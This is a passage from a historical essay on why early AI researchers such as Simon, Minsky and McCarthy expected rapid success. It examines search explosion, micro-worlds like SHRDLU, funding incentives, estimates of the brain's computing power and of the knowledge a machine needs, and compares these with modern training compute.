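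Simon published the ant parable years after the forecasts of 1957 and 1960, so it cannot have caused them, but he may well have held the view behind it earlier. He and Newell had been studying people thinking aloud since the summer of 1957, a few months before the banquet talk.

### Programs that improve themselves

If machines could take over the research, people would not have to solve every remaining problem themselves. In his Scientific American article, Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both. A machine with a model of its own workings could treat improving itself as another problem to solve. Then "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and he thought it unreasonable to suppose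 that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and stop there.

Good had made much the same argument in 1959. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur.

The argument gives a reason to expect rapid progress once programs can improve themselves, but no estimate of how long it will take to reach that point. Minsky accepted this, writing that it was "hard to say how close we are to this threshold". His own evidence suggested it was not very close. Early attempts at programs that organised themselves had failed because they relied too much on random trial and error. The Carnegie group had tried to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own descriptions of problems, but left the work unfinished when the programs involved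 could not communicate properly. Existing programs could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky thought better programming tools would probably allow somebody to finish the Carnegie project, but he did not describe any program that had come near the threshold.

Samuel, who had more experience of machine learning than almost anyone, drew the opposite conclusion. His checkers program had learned to beat him consistently, but he had chosen which features of the board it considered. He told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He also said that teaching a machine to be intelligent probably takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. If he was right, researchers would have to understand intelligence first and could not rely on self-improving programs to do it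 for them.

### How a search tree grows

Suppose every position in a game allows b legal moves. One move by one player, called a ply, leads to b positions. Each of these allows b replies, so there are b × b positions after two plies and b to the power d after d plies. The full tree is only slightly larger, because almost all of its positions are in the last layer.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead three moves by each side therefore means examining about 1.8 billion positions (35^6). A computer that examined 1,000 positions a second would need three weeks to choose a move. Even that speed is a high estimate for the IBM 704, which at that rate could execute only about 40 instructions per position.

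A machine a thousand times faster would do the same search in half an hour. If it ran for the full three weeks, it would search only about two plies deeper, because each extra ply multiplies the work by 35 (log 1,000 / log 35 = 1.94). A machine a million times faster would gain just under four plies. This is the combinatorial explosion, in which the work grows exponentially with the length of the solution, so even enormous improvements in hardware add only a few more steps.

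Programs can avoid some of the work without losing accuracy. Say a player has found that move A leads to an even position if the opponent replies well. The player now considers move B, and the first reply examined wins the player's queen for nothing. The player doesn't need to look at the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. Applying this reasoning throughout the tree is called alpha-beta pruning. Several researchers invented it independently, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists Newell and Simon, McCarthy, Samuel and the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno.

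The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it examines falls from b^d to about 2b^(d/2).

| Plies ahead | Final positions, full search | Final positions, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 105 million |
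| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 3.7 billion |

At best, pruning doubles the depth a program can reach for roughly the same effort. This matters a great deal in chess, but the effort still grows exponentially with depth, as if each position had about six moves instead of 35.

Simon and Minsky knew about the combinatorial explosion. In a 1966 article, Minsky put the number of possibilities at 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess, and concluded that programs need heuristics, or rules for trying the likeliest routes first. They were counting on heuristics to limit the search, and this worked on small problems.

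Small problems, however, are a poor test of whether a heuristic is good enough. On a problem that takes ten steps, a program whose heuristics leave two plausible options at each step has about 1,000 sequences to search, while one whose heuristics leave an average of 1.1 has about three. Both can finish, so both look successful. On a problem that takes a hundred steps, the second program has about 14,000 sequences to search, but the first has more than 10³⁰ and will never finish.

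In their December 1970 funding proposal, Minsky and Papert wrote that a typical theorem-proving program does a presentable job on a restricted body of knowledge, but that when researchers relax the restrictions, "it grinds to an exponential stop of one sort or another".

Mathematicians soon gave a reason to think that no general method would remove the difficulty. In 1971 Stephen Cook studied satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the letters in a formula of elementary logic can be marked true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed answer is easy to check, but trying every combination takes 2 to the power n attempts for n letters, which is four for two letters and about 10 to the power 30 for a hundred. Cook proved that a fast method for satisfiability would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the time grows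 no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that the same is true of 21 problems, including ones about scheduling jobs and packing a knapsack. Such problems are called NP-complete.

This applies to the kind of logic AI began with. In the chapter that the Logic Theorist worked on, a formula is a theorem exactly when no assignment of truth values makes its negation true. Wang's program proved all the theorems in that chapter in minutes because the formulas were short. Nobody has found a method that stays fast for every long formula, or proved that none exists.

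NP-completeness is weaker evidence against the founders than it might seem. It concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, while heuristics are meant to find good-enough answers to typical ones. People don't solve the hardest cases quickly either, so human-level AI would not have to. The first NP-completeness results also came after all the famous forecasts. Before 1971 a researcher could reasonably hope that somebody would find a general method that made search fast, a hope that has since required a solution to a central open problem in mathematics.

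### Micro-worlds and SHRDLU

Researchers could postpone the combinatorial explosion by choosing small domains. Minsky and Papert called such a domain a micro-world, a fairyland so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They defended the method by comparing it to an engineer who first imagines a machine with perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations absurdly predict infinite resistance at a certain frequency, but the engineer learns from this where to look for something interesting in the real machine. The engineer then uses a second, slightly more realistic model for that region.

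The most impressive micro-world was a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A computer at MIT showed it on a screen, along with a simulated arm. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student, wrote a program called SHRDLU that moved the arm and discussed the scene in typed English. Minsky and Papert included a sample conversation, dated 4 July 1970, in their proposal.

The conversation is still remarkable. When the operator tells the program to grasp the pyramid, it replies that there are several and it doesn't understand which one he means. When he asks whether the table can pick up blocks, it answers no. He says that he likes blocks that are not red but doesn't like anything that supports a pyramid, and the program infers that he doesn't like the box but likes two of the things in it. It doesn't know the word "steeple", so he defines a steeple as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid,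 and it builds one. He also asks why it moved a certain object, and then asks why again after each answer. The program explains each action by the goal it served, and finally answers "because you asked me to".

Winograd achieved this by combining grammar, meaning and knowledge of the scene. Earlier programs had looked for key words or tried to finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before interpreting its meaning. SHRDLU checked the scene while it was still working out the grammar. If a phrase had two readings and only one matched something on the table, SHRDLU chose that reading.

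But this depended on the table being almost empty. With only a handful of objects, the program could check every possible referent of a phrase. It had a complete record of the scene and of its own actions, so if it found no sixth block, it could correctly conclude that there wasn't one. Winograd had already decided that only shape, colour, size and position mattered. A stranger reading the conversation would think the program understood English, and couldn't tell how much its success depended on the simplicity of the scene.

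Planning was easy for the same reason. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements of stacks: all separate, six ways of putting one on another, and six towers of three. If any block can stand on any other, ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and twenty have more than 10²⁰. So a program that relied on trying the possibilities would fail once there were enough blocks, even without new kinds of objects such as a cup or a piece of string.

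Minsky and Papert warned that the demonstration "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation", that the conversation used most of the program's small vocabulary, and that the program would not work as well if the operator changed the subject. After the transcript they repeated the warning, noting that the program seemed to have a good grip on geometry but could not discuss the relations between the faces and edges of its own blocks. They added that it was too early to know which extensions would be the most difficult.

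Computer vision had the same weakness. The programs of 1970 worked well only on clean geometrical scenes with few shadows or reflections, and were not ready for a desk littered with books and pens.

Micro-worlds have served physics well because friction is usually a small correction to a model without it. The blocks world left out most of what people do when they act sensibly, which is to decide what is relevant and cope with things that nobody has described in advance. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered it as growing explosively. A few years later, according to McCorduck's history, which Muehlhauser quotes, he had concluded that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". The Outline's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Winograd, too, grew increasingly doubtful during the 1970s of the approach that had made him famous.

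### Money and exaggeration

Another explanation is that the founders had reasons to sound optimistic whatever they believed. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, calls them "consummate promise makers". He argues that Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts led ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to pay attention to AI and then to fund it on an unprecedented scale.

No document shows that a funder acted because of the forecasts, so Garvey's claim that they brought in the money is an inference. The dates also make it hard to establish. Simon spoke in November 1957, and the government did not create ARPA until 1958, so he could not have been seeking its grants. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, dates the surge in funding to the years after 1961, when the government chose ARPA to lead the funding of computer science. Simon did have other military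 connections, since RAND worked mainly for the Air Force and the society he addressed had close ties to the armed forces.

In their reply to Bellman, which Garvey quotes, Simon and Newell said their motive was to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to concern themselves with important developments that they judged to be only a decade off. They were admitting that they hoped to influence people, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast and thought society should prepare for it would say the same thing.

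Simon and Minsky may have predicted early success because forecasting carried prestige. Simon spoke in 1957, six weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and told his audience that they lived in an age of "nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". Predictions about machines were in demand. Garvey cites a government bibliography that lists more than 800 publications on the effects of automation between 1956 and 1963. Skinner describes the early 1960s as a time of great faith in technology, with new vaccines and a plan to land on the Moon. That mood may have made bold dates easier to believe and print, but we can only guess whether it led Simon or Minsky to choose them. A bold forecast also does not seem to have been a safe way to win respect, since Bellman responded to Simon's talk by writing that such statements might be magnificent but were "not scientific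 writing".

The evidence that money encouraged exaggeration is better for the later 1960s, when the laboratories depended on ARPA. In a passage Garvey takes from Crevier's history of AI, Moravec recalled that many researchers were "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". He said their first promises to ARPA had been much too optimistic, and they delivered far less. They felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. This account is plausible, but Moravec was born in 1948 and cannot have seen the earliest promises being made. He also doesn't explain how the exaggeration began, only how it grew.

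There is little sign that Simon or Minsky privately expected less than they said in public. Simon repeated his chess forecast only three years before its deadline, and Minsky published his own forecast in a textbook for computing students, not funders. Minsky's December 1970 proposal to ARPA, which compared programs unfavorably to a small child, was more modest than either forecast.

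## How much computing power did they think was needed?

Hardly anyone who predicted thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s said how large or fast the machines would have to be. Simon and Minsky seem never to have published a careful estimate of the speed required, though a few of their contemporaries guessed how much storage would be needed. The field's founders generally assumed that computers were already good enough, or soon would be, and that the hard part was writing the programs.

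### Early guesses

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the best-known early figure in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing thought that in about fifty years, a computer with a billion bits of storage would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

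Turing cited estimates of the brain's capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, and supposed that people use most of their storage to keep visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He therefore thought a billion bits should be enough to play the imitation game, at least "against a blind man". For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion bits. He also thought computers probably didn't need to get any faster, because their components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he regarded as a margin of safety.

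The computer's speed advantage over a nerve cell was too small to make up for the number of cells in a brain. A brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, many working at the same time, while a computer of 1950 performed one operation at a time. Even if each operation did as much as one step of a nerve cell, a component a thousand times faster than a cell could do the work of only a thousand cells.

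The machines behind the early forecasts also had far less storage than Turing's figure. The JOHNNIAC's core memory was about 1/6,000 of that figure, and the largest memory for the IBM 704 was about 1/850 of it.

In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, granted that computers might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle" was that nobody could yet write programs that took full advantage of existing machines, "not lack of machine capacity". They gave no figures for the speed or memory needed.

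Minsky went further at the 1961 panel discussion where he made his bets about reading print and handwriting. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he said it was still possible, "although I doubt it", that an IBM 704 could be "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. His evidence was that the 704 was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years earlier. The machine hadn't changed, so the programs must have improved. This was a good reason to think programmers had not yet reached the hardware's limits, but it didn't show how far off those limits were.

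Shannon spoke at the same event and had more doubts about the hardware. He agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, but pointed out that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another. He also thought that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might take a different type of computer, with many components sharing each job, as nerve cells seem to. Two years later he wrote that simulated nerve nets had at most a few thousand cells, compared with the brain's then-estimated total of about ten billion. He still expected components to shrink so fast that the hardware would be ready if somebody solved the theoretical problem, but wrote that he would not have known how to connect ten billion circuit elements if engineers had given them to him.

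In his 1970 *Life* article, Darrach gave "one estimate" of the brain's storage as a trillion bits, a thousand times what Turing had thought sufficient. By his account, the largest standard computer on the market held about 36 million bits, and someone was already planning one that would hold more than a trillion. He added that sophisticated programming mattered more than the size of the hardware. Darrach is an unreliable witness, and he didn't say where the trillion came from, but this opinion about programming was common among the people he interviewed.

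### "If only we knew how to program them"

Minsky kept to this view for the rest of his career, though his figures changed. In a 1990 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he expected desktop computers to do ten billion operations a second by some time between 2000 and 2010, and said he wouldn't be surprised if that were enough for everything a human brain does. He added that it might take ten or twenty years longer. Although he had published dates for earlier predictions, he said in the interview that he had never tended to think about "how long things would take or how hard they were".

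Six years later, Minsky no longer thought it necessary to wait. In *Smart Machines* (1996), he wrote that computers were already powerful enough to simulate artificial minds, if somebody described those minds clearly enough for programmers to program them. An ordinary computer that year still performed far fewer than ten billion operations a second. In Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, the futurist J. Storrs Hall reported that Minsky "keeps insisting" that the available processing power was adequate. For convenience, Hall took this to mean 10¹¹ operations a second, the speed of a top-end personal computer in 2007, but the number is his, not Minsky's.

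McCarthy thought even less computing power was needed. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough to be intelligent, "if only we knew how to program them". The machines in AI laboratories in 1977 executed roughly a million instructions a second.

He reasoned that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand the intellectual mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. His example was chess, where the programs that played at grandmaster level examined vastly more positions than any human player. No result could count against this rule, because he could attribute both a slow machine's failure and a fast machine's success to the programmers' lack of understanding. The rule also holds only if human thinking takes little computation, which Moravec disputed.

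### From the retina to the brain

Moravec was a graduate student working on robot vision in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford when he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* in 1976. He argued that AI researchers were badly short of computing power and that the shortage was distorting their work. By the late 1970s he had calculated that a typical computer, which did a million simple steps a second, was a million times less powerful than a human brain.

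Moravec (1998) made his fullest case two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and engineers had written programs that do a similar job. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

1. The human retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
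2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a similar image. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

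The IBM 704 ran 40,000 instructions a second, so it could do arithmetic millions of times faster than a person with a pencil. By Moravec's measure, however, it had only 1/25,000 of the power of a single retina. Hall thinks nobody can really blame the early researchers for missing this, because it must have been inconceivable that a computer that easily solved differential equations lacked the power to play with children's blocks.

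Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's results, which is less than would be needed to simulate its cells. His total works out to about 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve cell. He said this was probably too few to imitate a real cell, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a cluster of a thousand cells does together.

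One of Moravec's two checks on his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This adds very little support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the retina calculation had come out ten times larger.

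Moravec also checked his estimate against memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and at one byte each they would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so the brain seemed to fit the same pattern. But the byte per synapse was a guess, and Moravec attributed the pattern in computers to what customers find convenient, since a machine with that ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second.

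### Was the retina a fair sample?

In one of several replies the journal published with the paper, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected that the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It is thin, flat and highly regular, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same space. Moravec accepted that the retina was atypical, and said he would use another structure if anybody had written a program to compare it with. He wasn't sure whether his estimate was too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution had packed the retina unusually tightly because vision matters so much to survival, and too low if the need to stay transparent had limited how tightly the retina could be packed.

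Sandberg also disliked scaling by volume and preferred to count nerve cells. He estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² cells and the retina 10⁸, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But by those counts the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells as the retina. Moravec had used a ratio of 100,000, so Moravec's estimate should fall by a factor of ten to a hundred. Moravec replied that volume was still the better measure, because one large cell with ten thousand synapses might do the work of many small ones.

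Moravec also underestimated the size of the retina. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but anatomists usually give it an area of about 11 square centimetres and an average thickness of roughly a quarter of a millimetre. By those figures, the brain has about 5,500 times the retina's volume, and Moravec's reasoning gives around 5 million MIPS, or 5 × 10¹² instructions a second. That is still more than a hundred million times the speed of a 704, so the correction weakens his estimate much more than it weakens his case against the founders.

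### Thirty years at one MIPS

According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near one MIPS. Around 1960 the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence. During the 1960s they had to use mid-sized machines costing a few million dollars, and for almost all of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which provided just under one MIPS. In the 1980s many groups bought Vax computers at $100,000 each, and later Sun workstations at $10,000, both of which ran at about one MIPS. Laboratories used the savings from falling prices to buy more machines rather than faster ones.

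The computing power available to each program then doubled every year, from 30 MIPS in 1994 to 500 in 1998. Moravec gave a figure of 1,000 MIPS for 2000 in *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to a later version of his chart. He connected this growth with practical successes. In robot vision, a program with one MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Good programs for reading print appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn new typefaces from examples came after 100 MIPS. A 1992 speech recogniser, which handled several thousand words from any English speaker, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits equivalent to another 100 MIPS.

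The standstill in computing power was probably shorter than Moravec claimed. He credited the IBM 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but IBM's own figure is a twenty-fifth of a MIPS. If IBM's figure is right, the power available to AI programs rose about twentyfold by the 1970s and only then stopped growing. The standstill still lasted twenty years, which was a long time for a field expected to reach its goal within a generation.

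The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that if Moravec was right that the speed of the typical researcher's computer set the pace of AI, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example with 1,000 researchers, each of whom costs as much as a 100-MIPS computer. If computers double in power every year, these researchers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. With the same budget but only ten researchers, each gets a machine a hundred times more expensive, and they reach it in year 14. Moravec did not expect the ten to succeed, because building AI would take far more trial and error than ten people could manage. His answer is sensible, but it implies that computing power was never the only thing holding the field back.

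Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these areas seemed to depend on raw speed. They worked instead on problems where they thought a program's performance depended on how much knowledge it contained, and faster computers would not necessarily have helped them. Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He said that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and takes trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks might appear if researchers suddenly got enormously powerful computers, but maintained that computing power was what limited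 progress for the moment.

It was also hard to say how much computing power a researcher really had. Some laboratories received a Connection Machine, which contained 4,096 small processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the equivalent of two of his desktop computers.

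### Later estimates of the brain

Other researchers estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 cells and assumed that each column was linked to 1% of the others. That makes 10¹⁴ links, which together carry 10¹⁶ signals a second if each link carries 100. Hall multiplied up to 100 billion cells by up to 10,000 connections per cell and up to 100 firings a second. He got 10¹⁷, which he cut to 10¹⁶ because the brain doesn't run at full capacity.

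The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the literature for Open Philanthropy in 2020, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He assumed a much lower firing rate, between one signal every ten seconds and one a second for an average cell. He estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing one to 100 calculations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

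| Who | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 2007 | Opinion that the computers of 1977 were fast enough | about 10⁶ |
| Minsky, in the WGBH interview, 1990 | Guess at what might be enough | 10¹⁰ |
| Moravec, late 1970s | Comparison of nerve cells with a typical computer | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, in the commentary, 1998 | Signals between columns of the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
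| Hall, for the Foresight Institute, 2007 | Cells × connections × firing rate | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The two lowest figures come from people who thought good programs could do the brain's work with far less computing than the brain uses, and neither showed a calculation. The other estimates are based on the brain's physical makeup. They differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, mostly because of different assumptions about how often cells fire and how much computing each signal represents. These estimates do little to support the founders' predictions, since even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a brain equals about 800 million IBM 704s in computing power.

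Copying the brain in detail would take more. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating every nerve cell as a simple unit that fires would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that adding the cells' electrical behaviour would raise this to about 10²².

### Storage, speed and training

A machine needs enough storage to hold its knowledge and enough speed to use it in reasonable time. If it learns from examples, it also needs computing power for training. The early guesses dealt with storage and occasionally speed.

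The founders were closest to right about storage. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and then took memory tests. People in these experiments never took in more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over a billion bits, an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

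Landauer's estimate is close to Turing's guess but nearly a million times smaller than Moravec's, which allows a byte for every synapse. Landauer's and Moravec's figures measure different things. Landauer counted what people could later show they remembered, so his total leaves out whatever a newborn brain already contains, and it may leave out much of what goes into recognising a face or riding a bicycle. Minsky saw no reason why skills should take more room than facts, though he admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate.

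A modern language model shows how much the three requirements can differ. It is a neural network, a program of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion connection strengths. At eight bits each, they take up about 5.4 trillion bits, enough to fill 4.6 million of the largest 704 memories. To produce one token (a word or part of one), V3 uses only 37 billion of these strengths, with about two operations for each. At 12,000 floating-point additions a second, a 704 with unlimited memory would have needed 71 days per token.

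Training takes far more computation. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, at about six operations per token for each connection strength in use, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Larger runs reach 10²⁶. At 12,000 operations a second, a 704 would need about 260 trillion years for a run of that size, some 19,000 times the age of the universe. This is an underestimate, because the 704 multiplied more slowly than it added.

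A run of 10²⁶ operations is large even by current standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, said in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year took fewer operations. A 704 would still need 26 trillion years to complete a run a tenth of the size.

These numbers measure the computation used by one method known to work, and other methods may need much less. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. People also learn with far less computation and text. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the large training run. Someone who read for twelve hours a day throughout those thirty years would read about 2.4 billion words, and V3's training text was more than 4,000 times as long. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because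 a child inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped, and no person knows as many subjects as a language model does, but it does suggest that 10²⁶ operations is far above the minimum.

No one knows the minimum amount of computation needed to train a human-level program. A 704 running continuously for thirty years would perform about 10¹³ operations. To train such a program on it in that time, researchers would need a method that used about nine trillion times fewer operations than a training run of 10²⁶. In 1998 Moravec recognized that training a program would need bigger machines than running it. He imagined factories whose supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot. In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky had little reason to think about how much computation training would need, because they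 expected people to write most of what a machine needed to know.

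## How much knowledge and programming did they think was needed?

If people had to write down most of what a machine needed to know, the forecasts depended on how much there was to write. Researchers' estimates ranged from a hundred thousand facts to a few tens of millions, roughly a job for a large encyclopaedia publisher. In 1984 a team in Texas began writing them down.

### Counting what a person knows

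Turing (1950) made the first estimate, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he thought his imitation game required a billion digits of storage. To fill it, about sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years, which is 3,000 years of work for one programmer, provided none of their work was thrown away. Working every day of the year, they would produce slightly more than needed, about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50).

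Turing wanted "some more expeditious method", so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The programming would then be fairly easy, and the teaching might take about as much work as raising a human child.

Minsky also hoped that machines would eventually learn for themselves, but he expected people to supply their initial knowledge. In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a book of papers mostly by his students, he estimated how much knowledge a machine would need. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, quotes the passage in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Reflecting on his own knowledge, Minsky could find fewer than ten areas in which a person has more than ten thousand "links". He thought nobody could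 list a hundred things about which they know a thousand things, or a thousand things with a full hundred links each. Each of these limits multiplies out to 100,000, which was his estimate of how many pieces of knowledge a machine would need to behave sensibly in everyday life. He thought a million, if well organised, would be enough for a very great intelligence. He told readers who were not convinced to multiply the figures by ten.

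In their December 1970 funding proposal, Minsky and Papert estimated that a powerful intelligence, well oriented to the real world, would need "less than a million statements". They expected compiling these to take many man-years, as it does for a dictionary or an encyclopaedia.

Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, made a fuller inventory in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988). He allowed 100,000 entries for words and concepts, 100,000 for general facts and 100,000 for goals. He added 200,000 each for things a person can recognise by sight, things recognised by the other senses, and movements. Personal memories added more than two million, if a person sleeps through a third of the roughly 36 million minutes in seventy years and keeps one memory for every ten waking minutes. The total was about three million items, and Cherniak worked with a range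 of one to ten million.

Minsky's own estimate kept growing. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) thought that knowledge of language alone came to millions of units. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) estimated about a million items for each important area of life. He argued that it is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred, and concluded that humanlike reasoning might need only "a few dozen millions" of items.

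| Who | Estimate | What it was meant to be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | a billion digits of program | playing the imitation game |
| Minsky, 1968 | 100,000 elements | sensible behaviour in ordinary situations |
| Minsky, 1968 | a million elements | a very great intelligence |
| Minsky and Papert, 1970 | under a million statements | a powerful intelligence at home in the real world |
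| Cherniak, 1988 | 1–10 million items | everything in a human mind |
| Minsky, 2005 | a few dozen million items | humanlike reasoning |

Minsky estimated the amount of knowledge in ordinary common sense by much the same method in 1968 and 2005, but his results differ by a factor of several hundred, which suggests that people are poor at counting what they know. In 1968 he denied that anyone could find a thousand things with a hundred links each. In 2005 he said a typical person knows hundreds of uses and properties for thousands of common objects.

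The early figures help to explain the confidence of the 1960s. Turing's billion digits could hold a million statements of a thousand digits each, and a thousand digits is enough for a long sentence. One person writing a statement every ten minutes would finish in about 83 working years, and a team of twenty in a little over four. By that arithmetic, the generation that Minsky allowed in 1967 looks generous.

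Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, objected early on that no list of facts could ever be long enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child who has found his toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big for a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel thought it "utterly chimerical" to supply a translating machine with all such knowledge, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus admits that this claims too much, since a machine can work facts out from other facts. A program that stored the sizes of a thousand objects could derive 499,500 comparisons between them. Bar-Hillel's objection therefore doesn't refute Minsky's estimate, but it shows that the number means little until somebody decides which facts to store and which to derive.

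### Power or knowledge

The successful programs of the 1960s contained very little knowledge. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) recalled that Slagle's calculus program, which earned an A on an MIT examination, needed only about a hundred facts. Bobrow's Student needed a couple of hundred tricks with words. In one problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92, which makes Bill eight. Student could set up the equations without any information about fathers or uncles, because it treated "Bill's father's uncle" as a label for a number. A million statements would be several thousand times as much as either program held.

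By 1970 Minsky and Papert thought that the field had to move from programs that work with a small body of facts to programs that work with a large one. They described two theories of how to improve a program that fails when it is given many more facts. According to the "power" theory, the program needs more computational power, which might come from a new kind of computer or from better general methods of search and deduction. According to the "knowledge" theory, it needs better ways to recognise, express and use the many kinds of knowledge that people have. Minsky and Papert admitted that nobody held either theory in its extreme form, but they firmly favoured the knowledge theory.

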